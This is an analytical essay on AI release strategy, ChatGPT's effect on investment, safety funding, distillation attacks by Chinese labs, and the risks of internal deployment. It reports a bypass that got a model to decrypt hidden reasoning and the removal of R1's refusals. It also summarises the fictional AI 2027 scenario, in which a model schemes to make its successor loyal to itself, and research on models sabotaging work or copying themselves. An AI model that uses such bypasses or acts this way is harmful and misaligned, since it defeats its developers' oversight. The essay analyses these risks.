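Anthropic could have started the rush itself. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), the company had about 50 people when it finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing the chatbot internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

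At an event in early 2025, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company delayed releasing the model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". In February 2026 he said on a podcast that the decision had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV. He thought the world had probably "gained a few months".

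Anthropic's six-month wait seems to have delayed the boom by about three months at most, because it could hold the boom back only until ChatGPT appeared. The rest of the wait lost Anthropic customers without slowing anybody else. The boom may have been delayed by less than three months, since a chatbot from a little-known company with few chips might not have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT.

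The delay may even have helped bring forward ChatGPT's release. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail reprinted in full, draws on four people familiar with OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had been working on chat assistants and had considered launching one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a competing product out as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later. The sources are anonymous and were recalling events more than three years old, but in February 2023 Roose had already described the same sudden order.

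Anthropic withheld its model from the public, but its main rival, OpenAI, still learned that it existed. OpenAI feared that Anthropic would release first, and apparently did not know, or did not trust, that Anthropic meant to wait. As with Khrushchev's missiles, partial information was enough to make a competitor hurry. A public promise from Anthropic not to release first might have reassured OpenAI, though Altman could not have enforced it.

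Amodei compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. He told Perrigo he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thought the decision had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars but had made its warnings about AI more credible. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that favourably contrasted Anthropic's restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had appeared to cause. Altman was reportedly displeased with her.

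The commercial damage from waiting did not last. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than the $852 billion OpenAI had reached in March (Michigan Public, 2026). Anthropic could not have known in 2022 that it would recover.

### Investment before and after ChatGPT

Private investment in AI worldwide fell from about $103 billion in 2022 to about $96 billion in 2023, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index report. But the part that went to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose from about $3 billion to about $25 billion. Investors were moving money towards the kind of AI that ChatGPT had made famous, while high interest rates were discouraging investment in technology generally.

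The larger increases came later. The next edition of the index revised the 2023 figure to $104 billion and put 2024 at $151 billion, a rise of 44.5%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in each of 2022 and 2023, and about $400 billion in 2025. Some of that went to warehouses and ordinary computing, but most of the growth was for AI.

Two funding rounds in 2026 together exceeded all private AI investment in 2024. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March. Anthropic then raised $65 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

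ChatGPT cannot explain all of this growth. Later models were far more useful, and companies paid for them because they could write software and do office work. Anthropic's annualised revenue (monthly sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion in January 2026, mainly from business customers. It is hard to estimate how much OpenAI's release of a free chatbot in November 2022 sped up this growth.

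### The argument over ten billion dollars

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. In early 2023, Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* against the charge that it had mainly made AI more profitable.

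Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable because he thought OpenAI's existence, earlier models, Google's decisions and better chips had also influenced investment. He thought Habryka's way of counting would make the effects of each cause add up to far more than the total.

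Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He thought this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of the variation. Products could therefore move investment by 25% of the total, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which he considered reasonable for the most successful AI product yet.

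Christiano accepted the figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, since $10 billion is only 2–5% of $200–500 billion. He also conceded that his objection about adding up causes had been too strong. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than the sizes of their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because √(100 × 10²) = 100.

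They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI. If progress kept pace with spending, 2–5% more money for one year would add between one and two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano guessed it would add less than a week, because shortages of chips and trained people limit what extra money can do. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and so did three to five times as much to speed it up. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and he worried most about new competitors.

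Reuters' account of OpenAI's plans, published three years later, helps to test these numbers. If OpenAI had waited to launch its assistant with GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the boom would have started about 15 weeks later. Assuming investment would then have followed the same path, growing at the 44.5% a year recorded for 2024, starting 15 weeks earlier made each year's total about 11% higher, or roughly $15 billion higher in 2024 alone. Habryka's $10 billion is therefore too low as a total over several years. But AGI would arrive at most 15 weeks sooner, and only if progress depended only on this money.

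It clearly depended on other things, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and companies cannot build chip factories in 15 weeks. A figure between Christiano's and Habryka's, perhaps one or two months, seems most plausible. This assumes that GPT-4 would have caused a similar boom without ChatGPT. If it had caused a much smaller one, ChatGPT's effect would be larger.

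### Would the gap have closed anyway?

Christiano's broader argument was about capability overhang, the gap between what existing technology can do and what people have noticed. He thought ChatGPT had a large effect because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. In his view, if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Even so, he thought it reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision".

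Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, objected in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that people close an overhang by discovering what AI can do, which is itself progress towards dangerous AI. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having a model reason step by step. A small group of players of the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for years before it spread. Companies then trained their models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture believed that the years of obscurity had slowed AI progress a great deal.

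Conjecture also rejected the excuse that someone else would soon have done the same work. It argued that few researchers work at the frontier, so even an obvious idea may go unused for some time. If every safety researcher used this excuse, each might speed up AI only slightly, but the effects would add up. Conjecture thought people would too easily find reasons to do capability research because it already brings money and prestige, so it wanted "overwhelmingly convincing arguments" before anyone sped up AI for the sake of safety.

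Conjecture's concern about incentives is a good one, and it applies to companies that cite public education as a reason to release a product. Its argument that a small early gain has large effects later, because capabilities grow exponentially, is weaker. The effect on capabilities does grow, as the effect on investment did in the calculation above, but a 15-week head start still brings any given danger only 15 weeks closer. To bring it closer than that, the early gain must also speed up later progress, for example by drawing in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out. ChatGPT probably did this to some extent, though GPT-4 might have drawn in many of the same competitors.

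### Christiano's case for sharing information

Christiano developed his side of the argument later in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He compared neglected improvements to "dry tinder". If people ignore an easy way of making AI better, they will use it all at once when investment rises. Finding it early leaves fewer easy improvements for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents (programs that use language models to carry out tasks) would slow later progress by about half a day, although he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable.

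Christiano thought that losing a whole day to get half a day back could be worthwhile because later days were worth more. Researchers would have more dangerous systems to study, and governments would take the problem more seriously. If r is the share of a day that comes back and v is the value of a later day compared with one now, the trade is worthwhile when r × v is greater than 1. With r at 0.5, a later day has to be worth more than two present ones. Christiano thought it was worth about twice as much for technical work and more than that for policy, so he was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good or bad overall. If r were 0.2, a later day would have to be worth more than five present ones.

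Christiano was much more confident about publishing what models can do. His "wild guess" was that this did five to ten times as much good as harm. Developers who underestimate a model may protect it poorly or trust it too much, and governments respond mainly to abilities they know about. People building AI already understand these abilities well, so they learn less from new information than outsiders do. Christiano also addressed the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which people had discovered independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. He thought it had spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick did not yet work very well.

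Events since then give mixed support to Christiano's argument. Governments did act after ChatGPT, as he expected, although the United States later dropped its main rule. But Google, whose researchers already understood language models as well as anyone, still changed its plans drastically when ChatGPT's publicity showed how many people wanted a chatbot. There is also little sign so far that early investment has left less money for later investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts that company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Shortages of chips and electricity may still cause the slowdown that Christiano predicted.

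His argument also supports publication more strongly than release, since a developer can publish test results for a model that it keeps to itself.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The claim that sales pay for safety is easiest to test at OpenAI, which made a measurable promise. In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, spread over four years.

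The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the chips OpenAI had already secured. If the company's computing power doubled every year, those chips would fall from 20% of the total to 2.5% in three years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

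OpenAI continued to do safety research in other teams. Still, the episode is strong evidence against the idea that commercial success makes safety research easier to fund, because customers were using the same scarce chips that the researchers needed, and ChatGPT's popularity made the shortage worse.

### Safety spending compared with capability spending

Figures for the whole field are rough, because companies seldom separate safety from other research. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe in 2022. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field on LessWrong, counted about 1,100 in 2025, including staff at the leading companies. By these estimates, the field nearly tripled in three years. Anthropic alone grew from about 50 people to 500 between 2022 and 2024.

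In a 2023 discussion, Christiano predicted that between 5% and 50% of AI investment would eventually go to alignment, depending on how serious the risk looked. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture expected 1–5%. Even if each of McAleese's 1,100 people cost $1 million a year, including computing power, the total would be $1.1 billion, or about 0.7% of private AI investment in 2024. By 2025, then, the share was below Alfour's range and far below Christiano's, though Christiano could still be right because he was predicting what would happen as the danger became clearer. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, some of which it can also use for safety research.

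Much of the money for safety outside the companies had nothing to do with AI products. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Another major source, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in the same month ChatGPT came out, which makes it harder to tell how ChatGPT affected donations.

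ChatGPT had a clearer effect on public money. Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. The American safety institute started with about $10 million. In 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with Canada, Anthropic and other partners. These sums came from taxpayers whose governments had become worried about AI, and would have been available even if OpenAI had made no profit from ChatGPT. They are stronger evidence for the argument that release draws attention to danger than for the argument about revenue.

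### How much of the money came from customers

Investors paid for most of the early safety work inside the companies. Some of Anthropic's first money came from Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who were both already concerned about AI risk. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had studied the inner workings of its models from the beginning, although the research had no commercial value for about four years. Anthropic had no public product for the first two of those years.

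Investors were still hoping for future sales, so releases may have helped indirectly. But some investors will fund a company before it has a product. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. The excitement that followed ChatGPT surely made raising that money easier, so this case doesn't show what investors would have done without chatbots.

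By 2026 customers had become much more important. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. EconoTimes (2026), in its report on the filing, attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements. Mowshowitz calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

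Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investors had therefore covered only about $10 billion of its past spending, less than customers paid in the first half of 2026. If safety work drew on the same pool of money as everything else, customers had paid for roughly 60% or more of the safety work, nearly all of that since 2025. The true share is somewhat lower, because Anthropic counts as revenue some money it passes on to Amazon and Google.

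So the claim that sales fund safety was mostly false of Anthropic in its early years but largely true by 2026. Those sales also funded stronger models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the company played down how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

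Much larger sums may follow from the rising value of the companies' shares. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's dangers, but did not say how it would divide the money between them. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If even a small part of this money goes to safety, it could exceed everything donors and governments spent on safety between 2022 and 2025. But it would arrive after the companies had already used revenue and investment to build several generations of stronger models.

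## DeepSeek and distillation: how released models help competitors

ChatGPT drew in rivals by showing them how many people wanted a chatbot. A released model can also help rivals build their own models. It proves that a capability is possible, which makes them more willing to invest in it. Their engineers can use the model to write code, clean data and plan experiments, or distil it by training another model on its answers. A developer can prove that a capability is possible just by announcing a model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-3 paper, but rivals need access to the model to use it for research or distil it.

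SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company finds a better way to build models and deploys the result widely. Its competitors then work out what it did and catch up, and distillation helps them do so faster.

### How distillation works

To distil a strong model, the teacher, a developer sends it many questions and saves the answers. The developer then adjusts a weaker model, the student, to make it more likely to produce the same answers. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service, often through fake accounts.

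Since OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024, frontier models have increasingly worked through problems in writing before they answer. A student model can learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone, because the reasoning includes steps, mistakes and corrections. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful.

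Attackers have found ways around such defences. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes how they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation with an OpenAI model, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Hiding the reasoning also prevents users and outside researchers from checking how a model reached its answer.

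### DeepSeek catches up with o1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1 and less than seven weeks after it released the full version. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 75.7%. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

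DeepSeek showed users R1's full reasoning, let anyone download the weights and published a paper on its methods, though it kept its training data private. In the paper's main experiment, DeepSeek trained its existing V3 model on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding correct answers. The model had no examples of reasoning to copy, yet its score on the AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then used some worked examples and further training to produce R1.

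The same paper has some of the best public evidence of how much distillation can help. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model from Alibaba by trial and error, and it scored 47% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with R1, it scored 73%. But DeepSeek thought that going beyond the frontier would still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

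Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to make R1. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that R1 came from the first highly publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek said in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

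R1's reasoning ability probably owed more to DeepSeek's own work than to distillation. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. OpenAI may have helped both companies most by showing that the approach worked.

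### What the alarm over R1 led to

On January 27, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. Many had focused on a figure of $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run of V3, not earlier research, salaries or chip purchases. The fear soon passed, and by July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion.

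Many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", according to Just Security. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Altman welcomed the new competitor and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but had already planned to release it around then. A week later it began showing users more of that model's reasoning, a small gain in openness that R1 probably encouraged.

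R1 therefore raised awareness mainly of Chinese competition. Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices because they worried about data security. Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of another Nvidia chip to China, then reversed itself in July. None of these measures required anyone to build frontier models more carefully.

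Governments had responded to ChatGPT partly by holding a summit on catastrophic risk and setting up institutes to test models. Officials seem to have drawn a different lesson from R1 because its developer was Chinese and close behind the leading companies. In the race models, developers have the most reason to cut corners when their rivals are close. Much of the rush would have happened without R1. OpenAI and its partners must have prepared Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, before R1's release, since they announced it the day after.

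### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo, the company told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to The News, which quotes the memo, OpenAI also wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that disguised where requests came from.

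Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

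The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
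| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

DeepSeek's total for those two weeks was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February, but not all of the exchanges were training data. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, showing them its answers, and saving at least some of the answers for training.

OpenAI's case against Moonshot involves much smaller numbers. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that appeared designed to extract reasoning, and it stopped the campaign on July 28. Small datasets can still be valuable. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere turned an ordinary model into a strong mathematical reasoner by training it on 1,000 examples of reasoning from one of Google's models.

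American security agencies have backed the companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and said they had been targeting US models since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the developers' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

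### Replies and doubts

China's Commerce Ministry first responded in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry called the accusations baseless, arguing that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, and that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). In September it described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

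The argument from timing is weak because MiniMax switched so quickly to Anthropic's new model, but the complaint about missing evidence is stronger. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, made the same complaint about Kimi K3, and some pointed to its technical innovations. Even Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

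Anthropic has explained more of its reasoning. It traced accounts through internet addresses and payment methods, and matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This makes it likely that the campaigns happened, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they improved the resulting models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in that question. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof the controls have failed.

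ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a rough comparison. In 2023 its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that distillation helps but that a Chinese company can build models without it. But ByteDance is far richer than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so smaller companies might fall further behind if they did the same.

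### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

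Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier.

Companies that trail the leaders can train their models for public tests, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The gap was smallest around the time of R1's release. All these estimates also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they understate how far rivals trail the best models inside the leading companies.

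Many customers can ignore a lag of a few months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. As Axios points out, most corporate work does not need the smartest model, so businesses can use cheaper ones for routine coding, summaries and customer service and keep premium models for their hardest problems. In the statement that CSET translated, China's Commerce Ministry says that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

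### Open weights cannot be recalled

DeepSeek cannot fix or withdraw the copies of R1 on other people's computers. Within a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid and published the new version. Most people outside China would welcome that change, but someone could use the same method to train a model to stop refusing to help with weapons.

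R1 had few safeguards to remove. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on it, and it blocked none. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to a student model. In its experiments, distillation from a frontier model helped a student acquire dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the transcripts contained little about those subjects. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, nobody can control the student, even though the original developer can still control the model it was distilled from.

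### How much would spread anyway

Rivals can also catch up by reading published research, including each other's, and by hiring well. A Stanford study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, so the company did not depend on people trained by American developers.

Chips are the main constraint. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model significantly. A shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive, because the teacher model's developer has already done much of the trial and error. The shortage also limits what a company can do with the teacher's answers, since training on them takes chips.

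If every frontier developer withheld its models, distillation of new models would mostly stop, apart from leaks and theft, and rivals could no longer use those models in their research. They would still learn from announcements, papers and their own experiments. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them. Chinese developers have at times been 14 months behind even with some access to American models, so without it they might fall well over a year behind, which would be a substantial but temporary delay.

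A company gains much less if it is the only one withholding its models. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil the Mythos models it kept from the public. Yet by September 2026 it was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier. According to Anthropic, Z.ai had instead distilled hacking skills from another American company's best model.

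### Blocking AI research but allowing other uses

*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests a compromise where a company releases a model but blocks its use for frontier AI research. Anthropic has begun trying this. If it worked, release would keep most of its benefits while giving rivals less help.

Anthropic's evidence shows why rivals want that help. Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to write distillation software and run training. Some evidence also suggests that blocking a subject can work. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up because of its safeguards and moved to models with weaker ones.

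AI research is harder to recognise than hacking. Much of it is ordinary programming and data cleaning, which paying customers also want, and university safety researchers train models too. A filter strict enough to catch a rival that split its work into innocent-looking pieces would also obstruct these users. Filtering out research requests would not stop distillation either, because a student model can learn from answers to everyday coding problems. Toner (2026) told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

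Checking who customers are may therefore help more than judging each request. Anthropic can now require proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from a country it does not serve. But one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Identity checks would probably make copying slower and more expensive without keeping out a determined company, and they would work better if every frontier developer adopted them.

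## The case against developing advanced AI in secret

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals nothing to distil, but it can still use the model to build a stronger one. If it also keeps the results secret, nobody outside the company knows how advanced its AI has become. Models have only recently become useful for AI research, so there is little experience of this kind of secrecy, and the case against it rests mostly on a fictional scenario and on reasoning about the consequences.

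### The company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and co-author Scott Alexander had criticised OpenAI's strategy two years earlier. The scenario draws on trends in computing power and test results, and on about 25 tabletop exercises. When it came out in April 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

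In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", a company called OpenBrain releases a capable model, Agent-1, in early 2026. By January 2027 it also has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company finds better training methods. Its safety team discovers that if Agent-2 escaped, it could probably survive on its own by hacking into other computers and copying itself. OpenBrain withholds the model, citing this danger, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. China steals Agent-2 in February.

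By June, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of copies of a successor, Agent-3, working on AI research. OpenBrain's methods are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI, while its customers still have versions of Agent-1. In July, other American companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and makes a year's worth of improvements to methods every week.

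In the story, Agent-4 has goals that its developers did not intend, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof. In October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it keeps using Agent-4, and a later model eventually wipes out humanity.

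### Who could have objected

In the scenario AI 2027, few of the people who might have stopped the fictional company OpenBrain know enough to try. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate in their notes that the insiders in early 2027 number about 200 employees and 50 officials. Only ten of those employees work on alignment, which is getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The officials care most about what OpenBrain's model Agent-2 could do in cyberwarfare. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined "deployment" as external deployment, so the institute doesn't see models that are only used inside the company. Rival companies ask for regulation in July, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support.

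A given delay hides more progress when research moves faster. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and half to more computing power, so improving methods ten times as fast makes overall progress about five times as fast. At that speed, a company that withholds a model for four months can get ahead of the public by what would previously have been 20 months of progress. This calculation does not depend on the scenario's dates.

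The scenario in AI 2027 only partly supports the idea that release leads to oversight. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, investors pour money into AI start-ups and most of the public dislikes the company, but no new rules follow. Congress issues subpoenas in October because of a memo about a model that nobody outside the company can use. In the scenario, news about the internal model prompts more oversight than access to the public one. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented both reactions, so the reactions show what they found plausible but are not evidence of what would happen.

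### Earlier warnings about internal deployment

Three research groups had raised the problem by 2025. In January of that year, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. Such tests do nothing to stop an employee from secretly misusing a model, or an AI agent from sabotaging research inside the company.

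METR's most distinctive point was that merely possessing a powerful model is risky. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast dangerous abilities before training, test for them before staff use a model widely, and tell the public how they manage the risks of unreleased models. It still supported testing before release and accepted that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection from theft.

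Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research that April, focused on what happens once AI does the research. They argued that a model that hides its real goals could influence the models it helps to build. A company whose AI kept improving could also gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed, so even an obedient model would be dangerous if the people controlling it misused that power.

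Acharya and Delaney (2025) treated internal models as targets for theft in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A model well ahead of anything on sale is worth a great deal to a foreign government, and they judged that the companies' security was probably too weak to stop one from stealing it. By this reasoning, a wider gap between internal and public models makes theft more tempting. They also listed things a future model might do by itself, such as running unauthorised copies on the company's servers or corrupting its successor.

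In an essay published the same month as *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo called training AGI in secret unsafe and unethical, arguing that a handful of insiders would have to judge whether the system was safe without criticism from other scientists, and that secrecy would leave power with very few people.

These warnings support earlier testing, better security and more disclosure. A company could do all of that without releasing anything.

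### How long models stay inside companies

Acharya and Delaney write that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, but few models have dates as clear as those for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos. In the legal analysis *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025, later updated), Pistillo found signs in the developers' own reports that staff had also used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could. Those reports do not show whether the time between internal use and public release is getting longer.

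Internal deployment seldom begins on a particular day. Anthropic wrote that its staff used several versions of Opus 4.6 during its training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". A rule that applies from the first day of internal use would need to define that day.

Some of this use is already AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as saying that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". But Pistillo wrote in May 2026 that nobody could yet automate the whole research process. *AI 2027* becomes most alarming after full automation, when people can no longer follow the work.

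### Why a check at release could come too late

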